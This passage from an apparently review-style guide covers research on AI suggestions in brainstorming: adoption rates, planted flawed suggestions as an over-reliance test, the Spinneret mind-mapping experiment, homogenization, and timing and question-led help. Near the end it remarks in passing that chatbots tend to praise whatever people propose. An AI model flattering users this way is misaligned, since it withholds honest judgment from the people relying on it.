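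Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, also found that people who had used AI more often relied on it more, but their results on incentives differed. They asked 360 people in a Venice laboratory to describe what they would create if they could make things with their thoughts, and 212 of them could use ChatGPT. Some earned money for each point of their creativity score, some competed in groups of four for a single prize, and some entered a lottery unaffected by the score. The payment scheme had no significant effect on whether people used the AI, how many prompts they sent or how much their text overlapped with its responses.

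The two experiments are compatible if what earns the reward matters more than how strongly pay depends on performance. None of the schemes in Venice specifically rewarded being different from other people. Jo and Raghavan's originality condition combined a reward for being different with competition, so their experiment alone cannot separate the two. The Venice tournament suggests that competition by itself does little. For someone running a session, asking for ideas that nobody else will have is therefore more promising than offering a prize for the best list.

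### Rates that count different things

Published figures on adoption range from under a third to over 90%, largely because studies count different things. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative decisions in teams, counted the distinct ideas in each team's pool before a screening decision. Teams that had AI from the start averaged 18.6 ideas derived from the AI and 1.3 of their own, while teams without AI averaged 3.9 of their own. Teams that had early access and also received a warning averaged 12.3 AI-derived ideas, but still only 1.3 of their own. Taking fewer ideas from the AI does not necessarily lead people to produce as many of their own as they would have without it.

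In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) measured how many suggestions for revising a text students accepted. Students at a US university wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 and decided whether to accept each one. The table compares their acceptance rate with the other figures.

| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
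| *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* | Suggested ideas that people copied | 29% (calculated) |
| *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* | Favorites of people with AI that came from the AI | 40% to 45% (calculated) |
| Tao and colleagues | Revision suggestions that students accepted | About 73% (calculated) |
| Atzori and colleagues | People with access who sent at least one prompt | 77% (calculated) |
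| Jo and Raghavan | Three-word sequences in a pitch traceable to the AI | Median 67% or 87%, depending on the reward |
| *Too Late to Prune* | Ideas in the pool of a team with early AI access that came from the AI | 94% (calculated) |

An acceptance rate depends partly on how many suggestions the tool shows, so the table doesn't establish that people are two or three times as willing to accept a revision as an idea. If the food-waste app had shown six ideas per click instead of three, and people had made the same number of requests and copied the same number of ideas, the acceptance rate would have halved to 14%. Acceptance rates are most useful for comparing groups that do the same task with the same tool.

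### Testing for over-reliance

The acceptance rate alone does not show whether someone relies too much on AI suggestions. A person who sees ten excellent suggestions has good reason to take most of them, and a person who takes only a few may pick the worst ones. In the experiment by Atzori and colleagues, texts that overlapped more with the AI's responses received higher creativity scores. People chose how much to use, so this doesn't prove that the overlap caused the higher scores, but it is evidence against the idea that heavy use is always a mistake.

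The important measure is whether people accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. Tao and colleagues tested this by deliberately putting flaws in four of their eight suggestions. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant source of data, one drew a faulty conclusion from possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. The students saw only a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the rest also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

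| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

When students had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, the overall acceptance rate fell only from about 73% to 64%, but the gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions nearly tripled. Looking only at the overall rate would have missed most of this improvement. Students accepted just as many of the sound suggestions, and both choices required a reason, so the extra work did not simply discourage them from accepting.

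Even so, students who had to give reasons still accepted four in ten flawed suggestions, often with comments as vague as "worth adding". Quick decisions were another warning sign. Among students who did not have to give reasons, those who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, while the others took 121.

Editing a suggestion is a less reliable sign of careful judgment. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) found that students who modified AI suggestions did not score significantly higher on evaluating information than students who accepted them. What people add may be more informative. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025), a study of 29 people, found the fewest new ideas in sessions where the AI supplied most of them. Sessions where the person and the AI built on each other's ideas produced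 the most, closely followed by sessions where the person worked fairly independently.

In a brainstorming session with clear requirements, an organiser can adapt the test by Tao and colleagues. If the brief sets a budget of $1,000, the organiser could add a few attractive ideas to the AI's list that would cost far more. People who accept these as often as the affordable ones are not checking suggestions against the brief. The organiser should tell participants about the planted ideas afterwards and remove those ideas from the results.

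An open-ended task has no obviously wrong suggestions, so to find out whether people pick the better ones, independent judges would have to rate everything the AI showed, including what people rejected. The food-waste experiment left out suggestions that nobody copied, so it cannot show whether people chose well.

A test of individual decisions can still miss over-reliance in a group. If 30 people accept the same excellent suggestion, each has made a reasonable choice, but the organiser receives the same idea 30 times. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the group's combined ideas with those of a group working without AI. Comparing them with ideas generated by the AI alone would also show whether the people had added anything.

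## Choosing how tightly to specify the task

A group could be asked for "ideas for the empty shop on the high street" or for "uses for the empty shop that cost under $1,000 and appeal to people over 60". The second brief rules out many of the ideas that people or an AI might suggest. In an experiment with the mind-mapping program Spinneret, people took more suggestions when the task was open-ended. However, a meta-analysis found that AI made people's ideas more alike when they had a defined problem to solve.

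### How Spinneret finds a suggestion

To find a suggestion, Spinneret starts at a concept on the user's map and follows links at random through ConceptNet, which is a knowledge graph (a network of related concepts). Bae and colleagues controlled how far it strays with a method by Aditya Grover and Jure Leskovec, in which the odds of each step depend on the step before. Suppose the program has just moved from "driving" to "radio". Each concept with a link to "radio" then gets a weight:

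- 1/p for going back to "driving"
- 1 for a concept that also has a link to "driving", such as "car"
- 1/q for a concept with no link to "driving", such as "orchestra"

The chance of each step is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If "radio" had only these three neighbours, p = 4 and q = 0.5 would give weights of 0.25, 1 and 2. The walk would go on to "orchestra" 62% of the time and back to "driving" 8%. With p = 0.25 and q = 2, it would go on to "orchestra" 9% of the time and back to "driving" 73%.

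Bae and colleagues call a walk "depth-first" if it tends to move away from its starting point and "breadth-first" if it tends to stay nearby. They reasoned that people may look for surprising associations in open-ended tasks and more obvious ones in constrained problems. In the experiment, the program alternated between the two kinds of walk regardless of the task.

Each request produced five words. For example, a user who clicked on "hawaii" saw "jellyfish", "aloha", "pizza", "tourism" and "island", and could add one of them to the map or dismiss all five. Users could also type their own concepts if ConceptNet contained them. When they entered their central topic, the program immediately added five neighbouring concepts to the map.

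### A film plot and distracted drivers

Bae and colleagues gave 24 people, most of them students, 15 minutes for each of two tasks. The open-ended task was to invent a completely original film plot, and the tightly specified one was to find ways to reduce distracted driving. Each person used Spinneret for one task and a version without suggestions for the other. Participants built a mind map on screen and wrote their finished ideas on paper.

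People accepted 45.1% of suggestions (183 of 406) for the film plot and 30.3% (101 of 333) for distracted driving. The film suggestions they accepted were also less closely related to the concept they had clicked on, with a mean embedding distance of 0.890, against 0.840 for driving. On a five-point scale, their median rating of the program's relevance was 3.5 for the film task and 2 for the driving task.

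One person working on a film plot clicked on "spook", saw "programming" and "kill", and eventually came up with a story about a German programmer at Halloween. Bae and colleagues also describe a typical driving session. Clicking on "listening to radio" brought up "noise", "textile", "pony", "reading magazine" and "factory", none of which helped. Another request produced "passing time", which led to the idea of finding out when radio stations have commercial breaks.

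| | Film plot, no suggestions | Film plot, Spinneret | Driving, no suggestions | Driving, Spinneret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per map | 32.3 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| Mean distance between concepts in the same map | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.902 | 0.937 |
| Mean distance from a concept to all others in the study | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.928 | 0.947 |

Maps made with Spinneret had about as many concepts as maps made without it, but the concepts were more varied. Variety increased by almost the same amount in both tasks (0.032 for the film plot and 0.035 for driving), even though people accepted fewer suggestions for driving. The acceptance rate was therefore a poor measure of how much the maps changed.

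With Spinneret, people wrote an average of 6.42 ideas for reducing distracted driving, compared with 9.5 without it (p = 0.046). Bae and colleagues attribute this partly to people repeatedly asking for something relevant and not getting it. One participant asked the program to "give me something useful, please!" For the film plot, the number of written ideas did not differ significantly, but people who used Spinneret reported less mental demand and effort and rated their own ideas more highly. The driving task showed no significant benefit of this kind.

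### Problems with the Spinneret results

The acceptance rates probably count requests, not words, because another test in the paper implies about 3,700 suggested words, or five for each of the 739 "suggestions". If so, people accepted about 9% of the words they saw for the film plot and 6% for driving. The comparison between the tasks stays the same, but the 45% figure is not comparable with an acceptance rate that counts every suggestion. *Choice Over Control* (2023), a study of people writing with a language model, also measured acceptance per request. The rate was 55% when the program showed one suggestion at a time and 74% when it showed three.

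The difference between the tasks is also less certain than its p-value of 0.00004 suggests. The test treated all 739 choices as independent, but each person made about 31 of them, and someone who enjoys odd associations will accept many. A rough correction divides the test statistic, here 16.8, by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is about 4 and the p-value rises to 0.04. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is about 7 and the p-value is 0.12. Each person also used Spinneret for only one task, so the comparison is between two groups of 12 people, and a few enthusiasts in the film group could have produced much of the gap. The finding about how far accepted suggestions lay from their source is weaker still, because its p-value was 0.03 before any correction.

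A simpler possible explanation for the maps' greater diversity is that accepted suggestions counted towards it. In the film task, people accepted about 15 suggestions each, and every map began with five concepts from Spinneret. If people kept all of these, about 20 of the 30 concepts in an average map came from the program. Only 45 of the map's 435 pairs of concepts would then consist of two that the person had supplied. The average across pairs could therefore rise considerably even if people's own thinking was no more varied.

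The distance measure probably favored Spinneret too. Bae and colleagues used embeddings calculated partly from ConceptNet, the same graph that supplied the suggestions. Concepts closely linked in the graph tend to have similar embeddings, so words the program finds by moving further through the graph will tend to score as distant. A map of completely unrelated words would score close to 1, higher than the average in either group. A fairer test would use embeddings from another source and leave out the concepts the program suggested.

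Bae and colleagues also measured the variety of the maps rather than of the written ideas. Adding "pony" makes a map more varied even if the word is no use for driving safely. They counted the written ideas and asked people to rate their own, but did not report ratings by independent judges. The reduction in ideas for the driving task is therefore the result that matters most to an organiser, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 6.1 fewer ideas per person.

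### Where AI makes ideas more alike

The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which found a small homogenizing effect overall, also compared four types of task. Dolan lists them as divergent thinking (such as listing creative uses for a paperclip), idea generation (such as suggesting ways to improve public transportation), writing and visual art. Homogenization was strongest in idea generation, with no strong evidence of differences among the other three. Dolan suggests that people rely more on an AI's predictable suggestions when they need a specific solution to a defined problem.

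The similarity that a defined problem produces by itself cannot explain the result, because the people working alone had the same problem.

The comparison between types of task is less reliable because the studies of defined problems may have used different AI models, given people more freedom to write prompts or measured similarity differently. A defined problem could also show a larger standardized effect simply because its similarity scores vary less from person to person.

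Other experiments also make it hard to state a simple rule. The toy task with the brick and the fan was tightly specified, and Knowledge at Wharton reported that ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped far more than those of the human-only group. But another task in the same series was so constrained that AI caused no clear loss of variety. As a brief becomes tighter, homogenization might therefore increase at first, then decrease because little variety remains to lose.

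*Partnering with Generative AI* reports two experiments that fit the rule even less well. In one condition, people wrote a first idea, saw three alternatives from GPT-4.1, chose a direction and then received three suggestions for developing it. When the task was to find new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers, their final ideas were closer to the centre of the group's first ideas than their own first ideas had been. In the second experiment, people proposed a product for UK university students that would cost less than £40. Those who received suggestions had much more varied ideas than those whose first idea the model simply rewrote (d = 1.04). In the car task, this difference was small and not significant.

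The paper suggests that inventing a product made people look for a real need, so they used the suggestions as inspiration. That is plausible, but the larger effect was measured against another form of AI help, not against people working alone. It is also hard to say which task was more tightly specified, because the car task restricted the materials but not the purpose, while the product task restricted the price and the customers but not the type of product.

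### Difficult prompts and high adoption

Ashkinaze and colleagues found signs that people took more from AI when a prompt was difficult. In their alternate uses task, they measured adoption as the similarity between a person's idea and the closest AI idea. Among people who saw many AI ideas, the rank correlation between an object's difficulty and adoption was 0.8 when the ideas were labeled as AI-generated and 0.3 when they weren't. This difference suggests that people deliberately turned to AI when they found the task hard.

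This finding is tentative because there were only five objects. Eight of the 120 possible rankings of five objects have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 7% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the finding speculative, although they also cite an earlier study by Roemmele in which AI examples influenced results for hard prompts but not easy ones. The prompts in the five-object study all asked for a creative use for an object, so the result concerns difficulty rather than how tightly the task was specified.

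Jo and Raghavan found high adoption in their tightly specified task, the camera pitch, where the AI supplied most of a typical text. They describe adoption as much higher in the pitch study than in the story study, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the pitch score used three-word sequences and the story score used ten-word sequences. If a writer kept each word of an AI draft with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, then on average 86% of three-word sequences would survive intact (0.95³), but only 60% of ten-word sequences would (0.95¹⁰).

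Jo and Raghavan chose the two lengths so that a sequence would cover about 3% of either text. That choice makes sense within each study, but it doesn't make the scores equally sensitive to editing. The story writers also had time to plan without AI, which could have lowered their adoption. A fair comparison would use the same sequence length and give writers in both studies the same opportunity to plan.

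Other signs, however, suggest that the tight brief limited people's changes. Requests for editing made up 38% of the story writers' prompts but were relatively rare among pitch writers, which Jo and Raghavan attribute to the constraints of the task. By the end of the story study, texts written with AI no longer differed much from unaided ones on measures of repeated wording, but in the pitch study a difference remained. The pitches were short and had to describe the same product, so writers had less room to rephrase.

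AI can still help with a tightly specified task. Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?* reports that ChatGPT kept its advantage in the creativity of individual ideas when the tasks in Lee and Chung's (2024) *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* became more complex.

### Why the two patterns might fit together

The difference between the Spinneret experiment and the meta-analysis may come from how often the suggestions meet the brief, though neither study tested this. Spinneret's walk starts from a single concept and ignores the rest of the task, so "pony" can appear whether the user is planning a film or trying to reduce distracted driving, even though it fits more easily into a film. A language model usually receives the brief as part of the request and produces an idea that meets it. If so, tightening the brief would lead users to accept far fewer loose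 associations, but would have much less effect on how many of a language model's ideas they accept.

When people often accept a model's suggestions, their ideas become more alike if the model usually gives the same few answers. Suppose each person takes one idea from the model, and its answers are spread evenly over 20 ideas for an open-ended task but only four for a tightly specified one. Two people would take the same idea 5% of the time in the open-ended task and 25% of the time in the tight one. People working without the model would also repeat one another more often in the tight task, so tightening the brief increases homogenization only if it narrows the model's answers more than it narrows people's own. The results for the brick and the fan fit this explanation.

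A detailed brief may also make people's prompts more alike, and therefore the model's answers too, because everyone can copy the same requirements into the chat. With an open-ended brief, people have to write more of the prompt themselves.

Some evidence suggests that fit matters. In the food-waste experiment, also about a defined problem, people copied about 0.86 ideas per request from the language model, while Spinneret's users accepted 0.30 words per request for driving. The comparison is rough because the food-waste app let people copy all three of its ideas, and a complete idea is more immediately useful than a word. When the students studied by Tao and colleagues rejected a flawed suggestion about data, their most common reason was that the source fell outside the topic or scope of their proposal, which also points to fit. A clear brief gives people a reason to ask for suggestions and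 a basis for rejecting them.

People may also use suggestions differently in different tasks. *Evidence-centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI* (2024) found that people focused more on exploring AI suggestions when responding to creative prompts, and more on writing their own text and revising accepted suggestions when responding to argumentative prompts. The study analysed which actions tended to occur together, so it does not show that either group accepted a larger share of the suggestions.

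One result from the Spinneret experiment suggests that fit is not the whole explanation. Breadth-first walks stay closer to the user's concept, so users should have accepted more of their suggestions in the driving task. But Bae and colleagues found no difference in acceptance between the two kinds of walk in either task. Perhaps even the closer words were too remote, or were close to the concept but not to the problem. "Noise" is related to listening to the radio, but it does not suggest a way to keep a driver's attention on the road.

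### Tight does not mean difficult

Tightness is how much the brief rules out. It is easy to confuse with how hard it is to think of an acceptable answer, how familiar people are with the subject, and how many good answers exist. Planning a vegetarian dinner for four that costs less than $20 is a tightly specified task, but most people who cook could suggest several options. Thinking of an unusual use for a table is open-ended, but many people would find it harder. The task of making a toy from a brick and a fan had strict requirements, yet the human-only group came up with many different answers.

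Each of these properties could affect acceptance for its own reason:

- In a difficult task, people may take suggestions because they have run out of ideas.
- On an unfamiliar subject, they may be unable to tell whether a suggestion would work.
- When there are few good answers, a person's idea may match an AI suggestion by coincidence.

The two Spinneret tasks probably differed in several of these ways. Most drivers know that phones and radios are distracting, but few people have experience writing films. People may have accepted fewer suggestions about driving because they already had ideas. Bae and colleagues observed that people on the driving task tended to turn to the suggestions only when they ran out of ideas.

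Whether a task counts as constrained is partly a matter of judgment. In a preliminary study with six design students, Bae and colleagues classed finding other ways to do a stapler's job as unconstrained and redesigning a backpack or a course webpage as constrained. Another researcher could reasonably have called the stapler task constrained too, because any replacement still has to hold paper together. The main experiment had only one task of each kind, so something particular to their topics, films and driving, could also have affected the result.

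### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would change the brief while keeping the subject the same. One group might suggest uses for an empty shop, for example, while another suggests uses that cost under $1,000 and appeal to people over 60. It could work as follows:

1. Write open-ended and tightly specified briefs for at least ten subjects, so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.
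2. Test the briefs on people without AI. Record how difficult they find each one, how familiar they are with the subject and how many categories their acceptable ideas cover, comparing equal numbers of ideas.
3. Select some pairs of briefs that differ in tightness but are similar in the other respects, and other pairs that are equally tight but differ in difficulty or in the number of good answers.
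4. Randomly assign new participants to a brief and to one of three conditions: no suggestions, loosely related words or complete ideas from a language model. Show the same number of suggestions per request.
5. Ask judges who don't know which suggestions people accepted to mark the ones that meet the brief.
6. Measure acceptance, the number and variety of the ideas people write themselves, and the similarity between different people's ideas.

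*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) ran a pilot study to find essay and story tasks of comparable difficulty before using them in its experiment.

If fit explains the pattern, a tighter brief should reduce acceptance of loose words much more than acceptance of complete ideas. That difference should largely disappear among suggestions the judges marked as meeting the brief. If difficulty is the main cause, people should accept more suggestions for the harder of two equally tight briefs.

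The experiment would need to be large. With 12 people per group, as in the Spinneret study, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Testing whether the effect of tightness depends on the type of suggestion takes about four times as many people as testing a difference of the same size between two groups.

The analysis should also check whether ideas meet the brief. *Partnering with Generative AI* notes that people using an ordinary chatbot produced relatively varied ideas, perhaps partly because some participants ignored the task's constraints.

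### What an organiser can do now

The evidence justifies matching the type of suggestion to the task. Loose associations are a reasonable choice for a film plot or an advertising theme, where almost anything can become part of the answer, but they may take more time than they save on a defined problem with a short deadline. The evidence doesn't justify loosening a brief just to prevent homogenization, because none of these experiments varied the tightness of the brief for a single problem.

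A language model's complete ideas are more likely to meet a tight brief. But an organiser who wants varied ideas should check how much people's lists repeat each other, and compare them with lists from a group working without AI to see how much of the repetition comes from the task itself.

Asking explicitly for originality may be especially useful when the brief is tight. Jo and Raghavan found that, even among people working without AI, a reward for originality made camera pitches significantly more varied on three of seven embedding models but made little difference to stories. They suggest that people already write varied stories without a reward, whereas a constrained task leaves more room for an incentive to help.

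If an organiser is unsure whether to include a requirement from the start, half the group can work with it and half without it. The organiser can then compare the two halves fairly by looking only at the ideas that meet the requirement. Suppose the open-ended brief produces 60 ideas, including 20 affordable ones that cover 12 categories, while the brief with a budget produces 40 ideas, including 32 affordable ones that cover 10 categories. The budget gives the organiser more usable ideas but less variety among them.

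## Choosing when and in what form suggestions appear

Once the brief is settled, an organiser has to decide when suggestions appear, who asks for them, what form they take and whether people know that a machine wrote them. Researchers have tested each of these choices, but mostly one at a time and rarely in an ordinary group brainstorm. Two findings on timing seem to conflict. People keep more of their own ideas if they think alone first, but teams that get the AI late gain little from it.

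### Before or after people's own ideas

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Everyone wrote solutions in a first round of five to seven minutes, then refined them or started over in a second round of the same length. Some people saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 at the start of the first round, others saw the same suggestions at the start of the second, and a control group saw none. Three experts rated the final submissions.

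People who saw suggestions early received the highest ratings. On a seven-point scale, the mean was 6.01 for those who knew the suggestions came from an AI and 4.94 for the control group. They also stayed closest to the suggestions, with a mean embedding distance of 0.59, compared with 0.84 for people who never saw them. People who saw suggestions late received ratings in between.

Fan and colleagues conclude that late suggestions made people change direction and think more divergently. The late groups' ratings rose by up to 0.88 points between the rounds, compared with 0.14 for the control group. But their solutions also moved closer to the AI's suggestions, with the distance falling by as much as 0.23. They still ended up further from the suggestions than the early groups' solutions, but this doesn't show that the late groups' ideas were more varied. Everyone saw the same few suggestions,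 and Fan and colleagues did not measure how similar different people's solutions became. The early groups also had two rounds to work with the suggestions and the late groups only one, which could explain part of the gap in ratings.

The paper recommends early suggestions for less creative people, but its results suggest that people who listed more uses for a brick in a test beforehand gained most from them. Among people who saw suggestions early, each additional use listed was associated with a final rating 0.12 to 0.16 points higher. In the control group, the test score made no difference. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, by contrast, the gains went mainly to low scorers.

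*Timing Matters* tested a stricter version of having people think first. Sixty people listed arguments for a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting more painful. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own before the tool opened. Those who started alone felt more ownership of the result (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and more confidence in their creativity (5.3 against 4.6). They also listed more ideas on average (5.6 against 3.9), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The variety of ideas within each person's list did not differ significantly between the two groups.

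Their ideas also overlapped less with the AI's, scoring 0.65 against 0.90 for people who had the AI from the start. Part of this gap comes from the design, because they wrote at least three ideas before they had any suggestions to copy. An organiser may not mind, since the rule is meant to get three independent ideas from everyone. A more serious problem is that the score rises with the number of suggestions a person sees, as does the adoption measure of Ashkinaze and colleagues. The score is calculated by squaring an idea's similarity to each suggestion, adding the squares and taking the square root. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to every suggestion would score 0.60 with four suggestions and 0.85 with eight. People who had the AI from the start may have scored higher simply because they asked it for more suggestions.

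*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that delaying AI text is not enough if people don't use the time to think. In one condition of this essay-writing study of 398 people, the AI would discuss the essay from the beginning but would write text only once the draft contained a position and a supporting claim. In another, it started writing text after the same delay, whatever the person had done. People who had to contribute first sent more prompts and, in a later task, checked AI-written passages for errors faster and about as accurately. However, the researchers recruited the delay group separately and later, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and arguing for one position is quite unlike listing many ideas.

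Thinking before seeing AI suggestions has a drawback when time is short. *Who Thinks First?* cites a 2026 study by Zhi and others in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when they had enough time. In a ten-minute session, requiring people to write ideas alone first could use up most of the time.

### Before the group chooses

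These experiments all introduced the AI while people could still add ideas. *Too Late to Prune* tested the effect of introducing it after a team has started choosing. 148 teams of three students had 15 minutes to think of products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, then 15 minutes to select and develop the best ideas, and ten to check the result. Four experts rated the proposals for creativity.

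| When the team had AI | Mean rating | Ideas written down before choosing | Proposals submitted | Submitted text that matched earlier material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While searching | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| While choosing | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |

According to the paper, early suggestions help because they give a team more to choose from. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the two best of four ideas are on average 0.66 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the two best of 20 are 1.64 better. A larger pool therefore helps even if the AI's ideas are no better than people's. Given how much the ratings varied, the paper calculates an expected gain of 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 it found. The calculation assumes that teams can recognise the best ideas. It also assumes that the ideas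 are independent of one another, whereas 20 variations on one product would offer much less choice.

Teams that first got the AI while choosing often went back to searching for ideas. They used 29% of their requests in that stage to look for new ones, compared with 11% for teams that had already searched with the AI. They dropped most of what they had written and submitted more proposals, but these were not significantly better than those of teams without AI. More of the AI's text also reached the final document without appearing in the team's chat (9.6% of the AI's ideas, compared with 3.9% for teams with early access).

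The 0.36-point gap between early and late access is fairly well supported (p = 0.018), but it is no longer significant after the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. The assistant was also told to supply ideas during the search and refine them during the selection, so the experiment varied the kind of help as well as its timing. The teams knew that quantity would count a little, which gave them a reason to keep late additions. Ratings of the same proposals by ten language models showed a benefit from AI but no difference between early and late access, which is a reason for caution about using AI to judge the results.

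The findings on timing can be reconciled by having people think alone first and then showing them suggestions while they can still compare all the ideas. Opening the AI immediately gives a group more material, but the teams that did this wrote down far fewer ideas of their own. If the AI was opened too early, many lists will begin with the same few suggestions, and if it was opened too late, the group will never have discussed some of the final proposals.

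### Suggestions that people ask for

*Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas* (Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues, 2015) compared examples that people requested with examples that appeared automatically. The 97 online participants spent 15 minutes thinking of products that could use a fabric that displays images. The researchers selected the examples from other people's ideas for quality and variety, and showed them three at a time. In the table, novelty is the number of standard deviations above or below a rater's average.

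| When examples appeared | Ideas per person | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| On request | 10.9 | 0.18 |
| After 30 seconds without typing | 13.8 | −0.01 |
| Every three minutes | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| Never | 10.9 | −0.18 |

People who requested examples had ideas that were significantly more novel than those of people who saw none or saw them when idle. But they did not differ significantly from the scheduled group in novelty or number of ideas. The paper also concludes that scheduled examples led to fewer ideas than no examples, but this difference was not significant. The only clear difference in the number of ideas was between the idle and scheduled groups.

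The result may also make requesting examples look more useful than it is. Siangliulue and colleagues removed seven of the 26 people in the request group who had asked for examples at most once. They did not remove people from the other groups for ignoring examples, so the 19 who remained may have been unusually keen to use them. In the request group, 84% of the ideas the researchers checked borrowed something from the examples just shown, compared with 53% in the idle group. Only four of the 145 ideas checked were near copies. Borrowing went together with novelty in this study, but the examples were varied and carefully chosen, unlike the answers a language model gives by default.

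Most of the 19 people said they asked for suggestions when they had run out of ideas, but six said they had asked before starting. A request button alone therefore doesn't ensure that people think for themselves first.

People may also accept a larger share of suggestions when they have asked for them. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek, 2023), 16 students wrote two emails each. Eight could click a button for text from GPT-3, and they inserted 54% of the results in one email and 63% in the other. The other eight saw automatic completions from Google Smart Compose and accepted 35% and 41%. The students who had to ask for text rated their enjoyment and their ownership of the text lower than the other group did.

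This is weak evidence about whether the person or the system should start the exchange. GPT-3 wrote several sentences at a time and Smart Compose only a few words, so the groups differed in what they received as well as in how they received it. An automatic completion also counted as rejected whenever someone kept typing. In a brainstorming session, higher acceptance could mean that suggestions arrived when people needed them or that people asked because they had stopped trying.

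For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people discussed the benefits and risks of an AI system. Participants preferred to start exchanges with the AI themselves, and they used it less to generate early ideas than for later work such as grouping ideas and finding remedies. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI offer only hints at first and step in unasked only when people are fixated or have run out of ideas. With AI, the assessments improved for a chatbot companion but not for a system that allocates donated kidneys, where expert knowledge matters more.

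The main risk of showing suggestions only on request is that people may not notice that they are stuck. In the tool's log, such a person's last six ideas might all fall into one category, with no requests for suggestions. Automatic suggestions reach these people but can interrupt others halfway through an idea. A sensible compromise is to let people ask and have the organiser offer help after a long silence. In the experiment with the fabric display, people waited an average of 31 seconds after their last idea before asking, but some waited more than a minute, so no single delay will suit everyone.

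### Questions instead of ideas

An AI can also ask people questions about their ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* tested this in its 486-person experiment on new uses for car features. Some worked alone, and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The rest wrote an idea first, and the model then rewrote it, offered suggestions or led them through a series of prompts and questions.

In the question-led version, the model first used facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields to help produce three alternative ideas. The person chose one, and the model then asked questions to develop it. One participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. The model pointed out that the cameras also work in low light, and the participant turned the idea into a security system that detects threats.

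Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the final ideas. Diversity in the table is an idea's average embedding distance from the centre of the other ideas in its group.

| Type of help | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.7 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.0 | 41 |
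| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 5.0 | 50 |
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.1 | 57 |

Questions and rewriting both led to significantly better ideas than working alone, while suggestions and free chat did not. Questions also produced a more varied pool of ideas than rewriting did (d = 0.76), but not than free chat did. People found answering questions about as demanding as working alone, and rewriting less demanding.

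The paper also reports that ideas became more diverse during the question-led exchange. It measured how far each person's first and final ideas were from the centre of all the first ideas in that group. This distance increased by 0.07 with questions, but decreased by 0.03 with suggestions and by 0.09 with rewriting. However, the distance would also increase if everyone's ideas moved in the same new direction. If all the first ideas were about parking and all the final ones were about home security, every final idea would be far from the old centre, but the ideas would be no more varied than before. The diversity scores in the table avoid this problem because they compare final ideas with one another.

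In the paper's 640-participant experiment on student products, questions again improved quality compared with no AI (d = 0.49), but the diversity results were less favorable. The question group's ideas were more varied than those the model rewrote in one step (d = 0.39), but less varied than those from free chat (d = −0.48). Suggestions led to more diverse ideas than questions did in this task, but did not improve quality.

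Questions from the AI therefore suit sessions where quality and ownership matter most, such as when participants will later carry out the ideas themselves. They have not been shown to reduce homogenization. Each participant in these experiments submitted only one idea, so the results don't show how much questions would slow down a group that wants fifty ideas. Signs that the approach isn't working include one-word answers and requests for the AI to answer its own questions.

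### An AI that disagrees

Chatbots tend to praise whatever people propose. Nemeth found that disagreement from a minority encourages a group of people to consider more points of view. Bouter and Saunders, in *When AI Says No* (2025), tested whether a disagreeing AI has a similar benefit. They had 22 people write three endings for a short story, read an AI's feedback on each one and then write three more. The AI played devil's advocate for half the participants and was agreeable for the other half.

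Three experts ranked the 66 final endings by creativity. On average, they ranked the endings written after critical feedback higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.111), and only one expert's rankings showed a significant difference on their own. The test was only for an advantage from disagreement, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value about twice as high. People also found the disagreeing AI somewhat harder to use (p = 0.050).

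The experiment is too small to rule out a benefit from disagreement, but it gives an organiser little reason to expect a large one. Criticism while people are still listing ideas would also break Osborn's first rule of brainstorming. It seems safer to ask for objections after the group has made a shortlist, when finding a weakness can save time. The approach has failed if people drop ideas after an objection without improving or replacing them.

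### Whether to label suggestions as AI-made

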